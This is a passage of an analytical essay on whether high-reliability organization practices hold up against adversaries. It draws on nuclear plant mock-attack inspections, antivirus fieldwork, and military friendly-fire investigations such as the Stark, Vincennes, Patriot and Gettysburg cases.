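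His best example is American air traffic controllers, who quickly cleared the skies of all aircraft on 11 September 2001. Their skills carried over to a real attack, but they were limiting damage after it had begun, and they bring aircraft down safely every day. The response also depended on having somewhere safe to stop (assumption 8).

The case for managing safety and security together is stronger when a security measure creates a safety problem. People used to asking how a new device might fail could have asked what would happen if the wrong person locked the cockpit door. Schulman argues that separate safety and security departments may undermine each other without noticing. He admits that combining them would be hard because it would require a wider search for threats, longer planning horizons, and cooperation between organizations and even countries. He names no organization that has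 done all this.

### Systems built to face an enemy

Military systems are a harder test. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, points out that everyone involved in running a nuclear plant or a spacecraft wants it to operate safely, whereas military systems exist because of adversaries. (Schulman's saboteurs are an exception to the first half of this contrast.) Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists six ways in which competition adds to the possible failures:

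- Each side has incomplete information about the other.
- Events move faster, which leaves less time to correct mistakes.
- Opposing systems interact in ways that nobody anticipated, since competitors are unlikely to share their software.
- An opponent can hack a system.
- An opponent can spoof it.
- An opponent can exploit its predictable reactions, which Scharre calls behavioral hacking.

Opponents pose a problem for high-reliability theory because, according to Schulman, its whole strategy aims for predictable performance. Operators need to know what a system will do, but an opponent that also knows can provoke the reaction it wants.

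An adversary can make an ordinary sensor fault far more dangerous without committing any hostile act, as in Scharre's most alarming example. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. Soviet satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. In a peacetime industry, an operator who doubts a reading can call the other party and ask. The Soviets had a hotline to Washington, but an American denial would have been worthless, because the Americans would have denied a real attack too. And if the missiles were real, the Soviets had only minutes to decide.

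His other main example is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% within minutes. The first official report blamed an automated sale that took 20 minutes instead of several hours, and the way high-speed trading programs reacted to it. Five years later, American prosecutors accused a London trader of manipulating the market with such programs, and a senior regulator said the trader's conduct was at least significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Researchers still dispute the causes. If the accusation is right, the crash was partly an accident and partly an attack, and investigators who looked only for malfunctions would have missed the attack.

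After the crash, regulators pursued "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. More than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre notes that war has no referee who can call a halt, so each military has to build its own safeguards.

Scharre's later doctoral thesis, *Autonomous weapons and stability*, compares the safety records of two American missile-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. It concludes that militaries are highly unlikely to achieve high reliability with fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own. Scharre's reasons are that testing and peacetime service do not reproduce wartime conditions, that adversaries are present, and that machines lack the flexible judgement Petrov used. This conclusion is a forecast based on related systems. Because the three conditions tend to occur together in war, the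 comparison cannot show how much of the danger comes from the adversary.

### People and AI as one organization

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich came to the theory through a book by Scharre, which described how the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them shot down an Iranian airliner. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich proposed that people and AI systems should together form a high-reliability organization where mistakes could be catastrophic. The AI should watch for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour, in the human team and in the surroundings. It should combine several different models, so that an error in one matters less, and send each problem to the person best able to handle it.

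Dietterich also argued against using AI where the people around it cannot work reliably. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales found 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were false. Dietterich thinks a police force could manage this by having people check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera could not rely on such checks while facing someone believed to be armed.

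His third proposal is for AI to monitor the human team for problems such as complacency and overconfidence, and to have the power to halt operations. AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), a later version of the essay, compares this power to the right of any member of a reliable organization to call a stop.

None of these lessons deals with a hostile opponent, even though the idea of high-reliability organizations came from warships. Dietterich objects to body cameras because the officer has no time to check an alarm, but he does not discuss wanted people who disguise themselves to avoid triggering one. Several models may share a weakness, as the intrusion detectors that Littlewood and Strigini discuss could. An AI that can halt operations is useful when the crew is tired, but an intruder who gains control of it can shut everything down.

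Later papers have taken up the proposal or the theory behind it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cites Dietterich in arguing that AI developers can learn from hazardous industries with strong safety records. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on the same practices for managing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) matches each of the five practices to a feature of its multi-agent design.

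Some of these matches are loose. *The Six Sigma Agent* treats deference to expertise as combining the opinions of several "experts" into a consensus, whereas on an aircraft carrier it means giving the decision to whoever knows most, who might well be outvoted. If the models make the same mistake, their consensus will also make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

A broader objection is that these practices transfer poorly to AI research even when nobody is attacking. Checklists work in aviation because people understand aircraft well and soon find out when they have made a mistake. Researchers developing a new kind of AI system often have neither advantage. If they copy burdensome routines that do not fit their work, the routines may become symbolic, and people may get used to skipping steps because nothing bad happens when they do, which sociologists call normalization of deviance. La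 Porte and Consolini found that reliable organizations knew nearly everything technical about their work, which fits this objection. The objection applies less to simple habits, such as reporting mistakes without fear of punishment, or to the daily running of an AI service whose errors soon become visible.

### Fieldwork with a real adversary

Antivirus companies face adaptive attackers every day. For *Flexibility vs. Structure*, Salovaara, Lyytinen and Penttinen (2015) conducted ten interviews at F-Secure, a Finnish company that protects computers against malicious software (malware). One interviewee called the work a "game of cat and mouse". Malware writers disguise their software and change it to get past each new defence.

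Salovaara and colleagues describe the result as a state of constant anomaly. F-Secure's staff always know that their software is missing something, and at any moment they are improving its detection of one to ten malware families. Like airport screeners, they risk two kinds of error, since strict rules block harmless files and permissive rules let malware in. The company cannot block a bank's website just because it cannot check everything there, so it watches such sites closely and strengthens its other layers of protection.

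Software examines all incoming samples, about 200,000 a day by one of the paper's figures, and passes a small share to people. Difficult cases go to senior experts in Kuala Lumpur and then to Helsinki. Experts write what they learn directly into the detection rules. The company typically reacts to new malware within a few hours, which can limit the damage from the repeated attacks that Littlewood and Strigini warned about.

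Salovaara and colleagues found evidence of four of the five high-reliability practices in the interviews. They attribute the absence of the fifth, sensitivity to operations, to automation, since software handled events as they happened and people analysed them afterwards. In a later article on the same company, *High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (2019), they argue that algorithms cannot adapt to situations their developers did not foresee. F-Secure copes by having people oversee the automated work.

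The study also complicates Schulman's account of a conflict between openness and secrecy. Security companies regularly share samples and knowledge with competitors, so defenders can pool what they know about attacks while keeping other information secret.

However, the study is limited as evidence that the practices work against attackers. It covers one company, which the researchers chose partly for its good reputation, as the Berkeley group did with its cases. In the later stages of the interviews, the researchers showed people the five practices and asked about them, which made the researchers more likely to find them. They did not measure how much malware got through. The interviews show that most of the practices can survive in a company under constant attack, but not how much protection they provide.

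Fraher, Branicki and Grint (2017), in *Mindfulness in Action*, studied the US Navy SEALs. They interviewed twelve current and former members, eight of whom had recent experience in Iraq or Afghanistan, observed training, and analysed more than 600 pages of Navy documents and about six hours of recruitment videos. They proposed adding comfort with uncertainty and chaos to the five practices as a sixth trait. This bears on Schulman's worry that careful planners may be slow to improvise. But the researchers observed training rather than combat, and they studied how people develop these habits without testing whether the habits make missions more reliable when an enemy is present.

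Few if any studies have followed the same organization with and without an opponent. Research on military accidents has not filled this gap. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes it as preoccupied with the dispute between normal accident theory and high reliability theory ever since Sagan applied both to nuclear weapons. F-Secure has no peacetime to use as a baseline, and Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carrier accidents in peace and in combat. Comparing F-Secure with a peacetime carrier would not help much, because a software company and a warship differ in too many other ways. A fair test would follow one crew with the same equipment through ordinary work and an attack, and count the same errors both times.

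## Mock attacks and break-ins at guarded sites

American nuclear power plants come close to providing such a test. The Berkeley group studied them as examples of high reliability, and every few years the same plants have to fight off a team of mock attackers. These exercises are an imperfect match because they test a plant's guards rather than the control-room crews the researchers admired. But they provide one of the few regular counts of how often a highly reliable organization loses to an opponent.

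### The attackers a plant must be able to stop

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, defines the design basis threat, the attack that plant guards must be able to defeat. The definition covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, and most of the details are secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* traces the limits of this threat to a 1967 rule, issued when officials feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida. Under that rule, private companies do not have to defend their plants against an "enemy of the United States".

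The NRC has expanded the threat that plants must defend against several times. It added vehicle bombs after the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at Three Mile Island. In 2003 it raised the threat to the largest that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to meet. Since 2007 plants have had to assume that attackers are willing to die, may split into several teams, and may combine a vehicle bomb with another assault. The NRC left out attacks by aircraft, since it considers defending against them a job for the military and other federal agencies.

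The design basis threat therefore depends only partly on what attackers can do, because it also takes into account what a private company can reasonably do. It resembles the range of analysed conditions that, according to Schulman, reliable organizations try to stay within. Guards can prepare thoroughly for the attackers it describes, but real attackers have no reason to match the description.

### How a mock attack runs

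In 2025 each mock attack, which the NRC calls a force-on-force exercise, took several weeks to prepare. Inspectors first spent a week at the plant, studying its defences and playing out attacks on a model of the site. They then wrote scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. According to a 2026 background paper by NRC staff, the mock attackers had two weeks to plan and rehearse, during which the plant could object to anything it thought unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat.

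Plants need notice of a mock attack because they have to provide two groups of guards, one for the exercise and one to protect the real plant. According to CBS News, NRC officials also argued in 2003 that a very realistic exercise without notice could end with someone being shot. The defenders know that the attack will come within a window of several hours, but not what form it will take. Both sides carry weapons that fire blanks and laser pulses, and sensors on their clothing register hits.

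The attackers try to reach a target set, the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose the spent fuel. In effect, it lists what an attacker must disable to defeat all of the plant's backups together.

An exercise is effective if the guards protect the target set and ineffective if the attackers "destroy" all of it. If the attackers destroy only part of it before the guards stop them, the result is marginal. If something distorts the outcome, the result is indeterminate. One of the NRC's examples is guards who beat the attackers with methods that the site's plan did not anticipate. This rule makes sense for checking the plan, but it gives no credit for improvisation, which could save the plant in a real attack.

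### From 47% to 6%

The NRC began these exercises in 1991. By 1998 it had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested (47%) had failed to stop the mock attackers. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stronger security at the plants.

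The NRC cancelled the programme that summer, and several of its own staff objected. The panel that heard their complaint (Gillespie, Ten Eyck and Beach, *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View*) found that regulated plants could do so badly because inspectors mostly checked whether they followed their approved security plans. Most plants did, but they could not necessarily show that they could stop the attackers in the design basis threat. The panel still recommended suspending the exercises until the NRC had resolved this mismatch. In November, however, the chairman ordered staff to restart them, beginning with the 11 plants that had never had one (NRC, 1998).

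Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), later examined reports on all 80 evaluations up to September 2001. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003) describes plants getting up to twelve months' notice, participants using rubber guns, and judges who could not tell when someone had fired. The attackers were off-duty guards and managers with no training in terrorist tactics, and some had an interest in losing. Many plants also strengthened their defences for the evaluations.

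| Defences in the evaluation | Evaluations | Lost at least one exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthened beyond the security plan | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As in the security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

The second row probably includes some plants that used extra guards. An NRC official told GAO that 52 of the first 55 evaluations used more guards than the plan required, 80% more on average. If so, at most 28 of the 80 evaluations used the normal number of guards, and at least seven of the 35 in the second row are in the wrong row. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of preparation, since plants that prepared hard may have been better run to begin with. But most of the flaws GAO found favoured the defenders, so the plants might well have done worse on an ordinary day than the 47% suggests.

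In 2025, by contrast, guards won nearly every mock attack. NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises: 30 were effective, one was marginal and two (6%) were ineffective. It covers 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a site that handles highly enriched uranium.

The 47% figure from 1998 counts plants and the 6% figure from 2025 counts exercises, so the fall between them does not measure how much the guards improved. A plant that faces several exercises has several chances to lose. If, for illustration, each early plant faced four independent exercises and had a 15% chance of losing each one, about 48% of plants would have lost at least once. In 2025 each inspection normally included two exercises, so two ineffective exercises could mean that 11% of the inspected sites failed.

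The scoring has also changed. Laser sensors have replaced judges watching rubber guns, and partial losses now have their own category. The NRC has made the design basis threat tougher, and the industry now has to train the mock attackers to NRC standards. Both of these changes to the attacks should make winning harder for the guards. Lyman agrees that security has improved significantly since the 1990s. The improvement is very probably real, but nobody can calculate its size from these two percentages.

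NRC staff wrote in 2026 that the exercises still uncover problems that a plant's security documents don't show, even at plants that have been through several inspections. In eight exercises from 2018 to 2025, the guards failed at the task being tested, but the NRC rated the resulting findings as having very low security significance.

### Who should run the attack

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to stop running the mock attacks. An executive order of May 2025 had directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor owners, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked it to end NRC-led exercises.

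The staff had proposed milder changes in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026). Plants would write the detailed scenarios, but the NRC would still choose the targets and routes of attack and approve the result. The terms "effective" and "ineffective" would be dropped, and losing an exercise would no longer count as a violation by itself. King also described plans to limit how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario could include, and to stop staging tactics that are hard to simulate, such as entry through narrow openings in a security boundary.

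The commissioners accepted the larger role for plants and the end of the labels. They went further by deciding that, after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will observe a single exercise conducted by the plant itself (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). According to Lyman, the staff had not offered the commissioners that option.

The NRC approved these changes partly because time-outs and simulated explosions can give an exercise a different outcome from a real attack, and because the labels encouraged a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC official Jeremy Groom argues that plants know their own buildings best, so their involvement will make the mock attacks more realistic. The NRC staff also expected their version of the changes to reduce the total time for security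 inspections at a plant, including the mock attacks, from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

High-reliability theory partly supports the argument about learning. People report lapses more readily when they do not expect punishment, and a plant that loses nothing by failing has less reason to arrange an easy win. That is a reason to drop the labels and penalties, but the NRC could do so while keeping control of the attack. However, dropping the labels will end the annual count of ineffective exercises, one of the few public signs that a plant's defences are getting worse.

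Critics object mainly to the loss of independence. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the new exercises to professional wrestling and argues that they violate the legal requirement that the NRC limit conflicts of interest. The NRC's own staff supplied good evidence for this objection. They listed three protections against such conflicts: independent attackers, standard laser equipment, and scenarios written by the NRC. None applied when the NRC only observed a plant's own exercise.

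The older arrangements were not fully independent either. Lyman remembers the NRC providing the attackers in the 1990s, but GAO found that the plants supplied them, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* gives the same account. After 2004 the industry managed the attacking team, at first through Wackenhut, which also guarded many of the plants. The 2026 decision continues this lack of full independence, but also removes the checks the NRC had added since.

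Broader changes may follow. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would loosen security and fitness-for-duty requirements. The agency estimates that this would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, and maintains that plants would remain adequately protected. Lyman objects that under the proposal, an attack causing a meltdown as severe as Three Mile Island's might not count as radiological sabotage, because the expected radiation doses to the public would be within acceptable limits.

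### Attacks without notice

Red teams, people assigned to attack a system to find its weaknesses, test airport screeners by trying to carry mock explosives or banned weapons through a checkpoint without warning the staff. In June 2015, news reports put the screeners' failure rate at 95%. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents* compares this with the nuclear results for 2014, when guards failed to protect their targets in one of 23 exercises, but acknowledges that the methods differ.

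The nuclear guards and the screeners were tested under conditions too different to show which group is better at its job. The guards know that a mock attack is coming that day, while a screener has no reason to think that the next bag differs from the thousands before it. The screeners' result may be a better guide to how people perform when they do not expect an attack, but the reported percentage does not show how hard the test items were to find.

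Guards who don't expect an attack can dismiss the signs of a real one. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. Dillon, Burns and John (2018) recount in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems* that the intruders set off an alarm, but security officers ignored it because Y-12 had hundreds of false alarms every month. Officers inside the storage building heard the intruders hammering on the wall and took them for maintenance workers.

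The officers had learned from experience that alarms were almost always false, and wrongly concluded that they could ignore them. If a site has 300 false alarms a month and one real intrusion in ten years, an officer who ignores every alarm will be right 36,000 times and wrong once. High-reliability theory holds that trouble gives warning signs (assumption 5), and it did at Y-12, but people had stopped treating the signs as warnings. Hospitals have the same problem without any adversary. After a heart patient died in Massachusetts in 2010, ten nurses could not recall hearing the beeps that accompanied his falling heart rate. An adversary can make the problem worse by setting off alarms on purpose until the guards stop responding.

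An announced exercise is a poor test of whether guards dismiss alarms, because guards who expect an attack within hours will take every alarm seriously. In a related point about risk models, Dillon and colleagues write that tests can usually establish how often a detector reacts, but that it is harder to estimate the chance that a guard will assume a maintenance worker set off the alarm and ignore it.

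### Practice against a live opponent

If ordinary experience teaches guards to ignore alarms, practice against people who are trying to win might teach them better habits. Nuclear plants improved during two decades of regular mock attacks, which is consistent with this idea. But the plants also gained better barriers, detectors and training over the same period, and the evidence includes no comparison group of plants without exercises.

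The air war over Vietnam allows such a comparison. In 1968 the US Navy asked Captain Frank Ault to find out why its fighters were doing poorly against North Vietnamese MiGs. One result was the Navy Fighter Weapons School, known as Topgun, which opened in 1969. Its instructors flew small, agile aircraft and used MiG tactics against their students, who then taught their squadrons what they had learned. Air combat largely stopped when the United States halted its bombing of the north in late 1968, and did not fully resume until 1972.

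According to the figures usually quoted, the Navy shot down about 2.4 enemy aircraft for each one it lost in air combat before the pause, and about 12.5 afterwards. The Air Force, which had no comparable school at the time, stayed at roughly two to one.

Training is a plausible cause, but it was not the only difference. Ault's review also led the Navy to improve the reliability and handling of its missiles, and the two services used different versions of them. Navy crews usually fought nearer the coast, where a ship's radar could warn them of approaching MiGs, while Air Force crews flew deeper into the north and met more of the faster MiG-21s. The later Navy ratio is based on only about 25 victories and two losses, so a third loss would have cut it to about eight to one. The Air Force was persuaded enough to form its own mock-enemy squadrons and, in 1975, to start the large Red Flag exercises.

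Topgun's instructors were useful because they fought like the enemy the students would meet. A nuclear plant's mock attackers may not fight like its real ones, because the real ones are unknown and the mock ones have to stay within the design basis threat. Guards may therefore become much better at stopping the attack they rehearse without becoming as good at stopping a different one.

For the same reason, a mock attack that succeeds is stronger evidence than one that fails. Attackers who reach the target set have exposed a weakness, unless some artificial feature of the exercise decided the result, whereas a win for the guards leaves open that the plant has weaknesses the exercise didn't test. By the formula for clean test records, two effective exercises give 95% confidence only that a plant would lose fewer than 78% of similar exercises. Further wins would lower that figure, but only for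 attacks like those staged. A real attacker could use one of the narrow openings that the NRC plans to leave out of its exercises and assess through other inspections.

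## Investigations of accidents on warships and missile batteries under threat

Mock attackers at nuclear plants fire blanks, but crews of warships and missile batteries sometimes expect a real attack within minutes. Military investigators have reconstructed some of these crews' worst mistakes almost minute by minute. In most of these cases, trained crews made the errors themselves while watching for an attack they had good reason to expect, and investigators did not blame enemy jamming or forged signals.

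### The Stark, which did not fire

In 1987 Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling in international waters. The Stark never fired a weapon, and both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors.

According to the redacted copy of Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation (U.S. Navy, 2018), briefers had told the ship's officers that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The day before the attack, the captain attended a briefing on recent Iraqi attack runs. The next evening, he told the tactical action officer, who ran the combat centre in his absence, to keep a close eye on the Mirage. But the officer gave little or no credence to the idea that it would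 attack, and the watch prepared to record data for a routine report.

| Time | Events |
|---|---|
| 8:50 | The technician who operates the ship's last-ditch defensive gun leaves for the toilet |
| 9:03 | With the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, an operator asks to send the standard warning; the officer replies, "No, wait" |
| 9:05 | The Mirage turns towards the Stark, and nobody in the combat centre notices |
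| 9:07 | The Mirage fires its first missile; the officer sees the turn and has someone call the captain, who cannot be found |
| 9:08 | The crew sends two radio warnings; the Mirage fires again |
| 9:09 | Both missiles hit |

The ship's second-in-command, who had come in on routine business, was sitting at the weapons console, so the officer who needed it had to ask him to move. The rules did not hold the crew back, since they stated that the Navy did not intend to "absorb a first attack". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. The crew had relied on the past record (assumption 4), in which Iraqi aircraft attacked merchant ships but not American warships.

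### The Vincennes, which did

After the attack on the Stark, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules, which emphasized that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board.

*Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) presents the findings of the inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. It includes reviews by General George Crist, the regional commander, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats. The airport was also a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of an attack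 around the Fourth of July.

Warships identify aircraft partly through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends a radio query and reads the code the aircraft's transponder returns. Early in the flight, an operator on the Vincennes received a military code the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was sending a civilian code. The operator had set the equipment to the range of the airfield and not adjusted it to follow the airliner, so the military reply may have come from an aircraft on the ground. The military code never reappeared, but the air-defence team remained convinced that it was tracking an F-14.

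A member of the Vincennes' team reported several times, eventually shouting, that the airliner was descending and speeding up, although it was climbing and his own screen showed this. The captain's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without checking the console in front of him. Medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a story reject data that contradict it. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* quotes Fogarty's finding that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

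The adviser explained that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The captain in turn trusted the adviser, who was his best air-defence officer and had served on the ship for five years. In peacetime research this would count as deference to expertise, but here it let a false report reach the captain unchecked. The captain had also moved the adviser to a new seat to strengthen air defence, which left a less experienced officer in the adviser's old job and removed a possible check.

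Only seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire, and the captain knew about it for roughly the last four minutes. Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been decisive, but Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report decided the outcome, because an aircraft at the airliner's actual height could still have attacked.

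Crowe also argued that flying in a civilian air corridor, or not sending a military code, would not have shown that the aircraft was civilian, since an attacker could do the same as a disguise. Nobody was imitating an airliner that day, but the possibility made a real airliner's normal behaviour less convincing. An adversary can therefore weaken the assumption that signals are truthful (assumption 3) without sending a false signal.

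However, Crowe's argument, taken to its limit, would make it almost impossible to clear any airliner near a warship. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, though his ship was not in the gun battle. Crowe's defence of the captain also deserves some caution because the military was judging its own conduct, and Crowe later acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters.

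### How fear of one error invites the other

A captain who is unsure about an aircraft has to choose how much suspicion justifies firing. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is attacking, H the harm if it hits the ship, and F the harm of shooting down an innocent aircraft. Suppose for simplicity that firing always stops an attack and that waiting always lets it succeed. Firing then does less expected harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

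p > F / (F + H)

If the two harms count equally, the captain should fire when the probability of an attack is above 50%. If a recent disaster leads the captain to count a hit on the ship three times as heavily as the other harm, the threshold falls to 25%.

Expecting an attack also raises p. Suppose an attacker is twice as likely as an airliner to produce a particular radar track. On seeing that track, a captain who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to 18%, while one who began with 30% should raise it to 46%. If the threshold for firing is 25%, the same track leads the first captain to wait and the second to fire.

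After the Stark, both changes would have made crews more likely to fire. This does not prove that the Stark caused the Vincennes disaster, since the earlier rules already allowed self-defence and a crew fighting small boats had its own reasons to be afraid. The trade-off is also unavoidable only when the crew cannot get better information. On the Stark, radar showed the Mirage turning, and on the Vincennes, a console showed the airliner climbing. Reading either display in time would have made one error less likely without making the other more likely.

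### Two aircraft shot down by Patriot missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, batteries of the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system destroyed two friendly aircraft.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broader than the Iraqi threat required because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The battery sent an IFF query and received no answer, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery also lacked some of the IFF codes, and because its communications equipment was still in transit, it had limited information about other air traffic. The crew believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide,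 and fired, killing both airmen.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes the second accident. Commanders reacted to the Tornado's loss by putting launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before each engagement. They left the system in automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it, but it could not fire until a launcher returned to ready.

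Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because of the precaution taken after the first accident, and because the batteries were in automatic mode, this order caused the first available launcher to fire. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

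An Army board recommended a reprimand because it judged that the officer had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and blames the Army for trusting the automation naively and preparing crews badly. His account partly vindicates his own warnings, which he first put in writing in 1992, but it fits the earlier record. The first Patriot crews had instructions not to use automatic mode, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army grew confident in it despite reports of close calls with friendly aircraft.

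The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later put the two losses in the context of some 60 batteries and about 41,000 coalition sorties. The loss rate is much lower per sortie than per battery.

| Denominator | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 2 in 11, or 18% |
| About 60 batteries | 1 for every 30 batteries |
| About 41,000 sorties | 1 for every 20,500 sorties |

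The first row shows the share of engagements in which a battery fired at a friendly target. With only 11 engagements, a 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 2% to 52%. The last row shows a coalition flight's average risk of being shot down by a Patriot, which is much lower because most flights never gave a battery a reason to fire.

Patriot would pass Roberts's test of avoiding failure tens of thousands of times if each sortie counted as a chance to fail. At the same failure rate per flight, airlines with 20,000 flights a day would lose an aircraft almost daily. Someone deciding whether to trust Patriot's next decision to fire should look mainly at the 11 engagements, because uneventful flights provide little evidence of how the system handles a suspicious track.

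Automation can also spread a mistake more widely. Scharre notes that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake, whereas many autonomous weapons can fail in the same way at once. Sixty batteries with the same faulty rule for recognizing missiles would be vulnerable to this kind of common-mode failure (assumption 2).

### A carrier group under fire

The Berkeley researchers based much of their theory on the peacetime flight operations of a carrier group. The carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts deployed from September 2024 to May 2025 and spent much of that time fighting the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the findings on four mishaps, in which the group lost three F/A-18 Super Hornets and a collision damaged the carrier.

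The most serious error came on 22 December 2024, local time. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was responsible for the group's air defence, mistook two returning Super Hornets for Houthi missiles and fired at both. One crew ejected before a missile hit their aircraft. The other missile missed the second jet by one or two aircraft lengths.

Several ways of telling friend from enemy had failed or weakened at the same time. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated IFF faults, outages in the data link that shares aircraft positions, and radar trouble on the surveillance aircraft overhead. The cruiser had also reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter. No investigator blames Houthi interference for this combination of problems. The operators on duty did not know the IFF was faulty, and the crew believed all friendly aircraft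 had already landed.

Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Holding fire, unlike aborting a carrier landing, may be the dangerous choice when a crew believes a cruise missile is approaching, so the habit of stopping when in doubt is much harder to apply (assumption 8).

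The group had become less preoccupied with failure before that night. The IFF and data link had been failing for weeks, but reports of the faults did not properly reach senior commanders. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the group. The group also lacked time to practice together. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, and a staff officer complained that joint training had left no time to try something, see it fail and try something else. The Navy also found too little "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough.

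The group's other mishaps depended less on the enemy. In February 2025, the Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt, with no attack under way. An impact 100 feet further forward would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*. In April, a Super Hornet and its tow tractor went overboard while the carrier was turning to evade a ballistic missile. The main cause was a brake failure, made worse by poor communication between the bridge and the people moving aircraft.

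In May, a third jet was lost when an arresting wire failed. Redundant checks on the arresting gear guard against a wrong setting, but investigators traced this failure to a malfunctioning damper. They cited poor maintenance, low staffing and insufficient training as contributing factors.

Some reliability practices still worked. Nobody died in any of the four mishaps, flight operations resumed within hours of the wire failure, and the Navy credits the crew's quick thinking with preventing injuries in April. The investigating admiral also recommended sending the Gettysburg report to dozens of other units. The group was less effective at sharing lessons internally. Details of the shootdown reached social media, and investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repeat.

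The deployment is therefore mixed evidence for high-reliability theory. The group recovered well from mishaps but was poor at noticing accumulated risk. But the most serious misjudgement happened in a cruiser's combat centre, not on the flight deck, where carriers earned their reputation for reliability.

### Friendly fire in the war with Iran

Similar accidents followed in the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026. In early March, a Kuwaiti F/A-18 mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) reports that Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before. Both types of aircraft carry IFF equipment, and it remained unclear why it did not prevent the attack.

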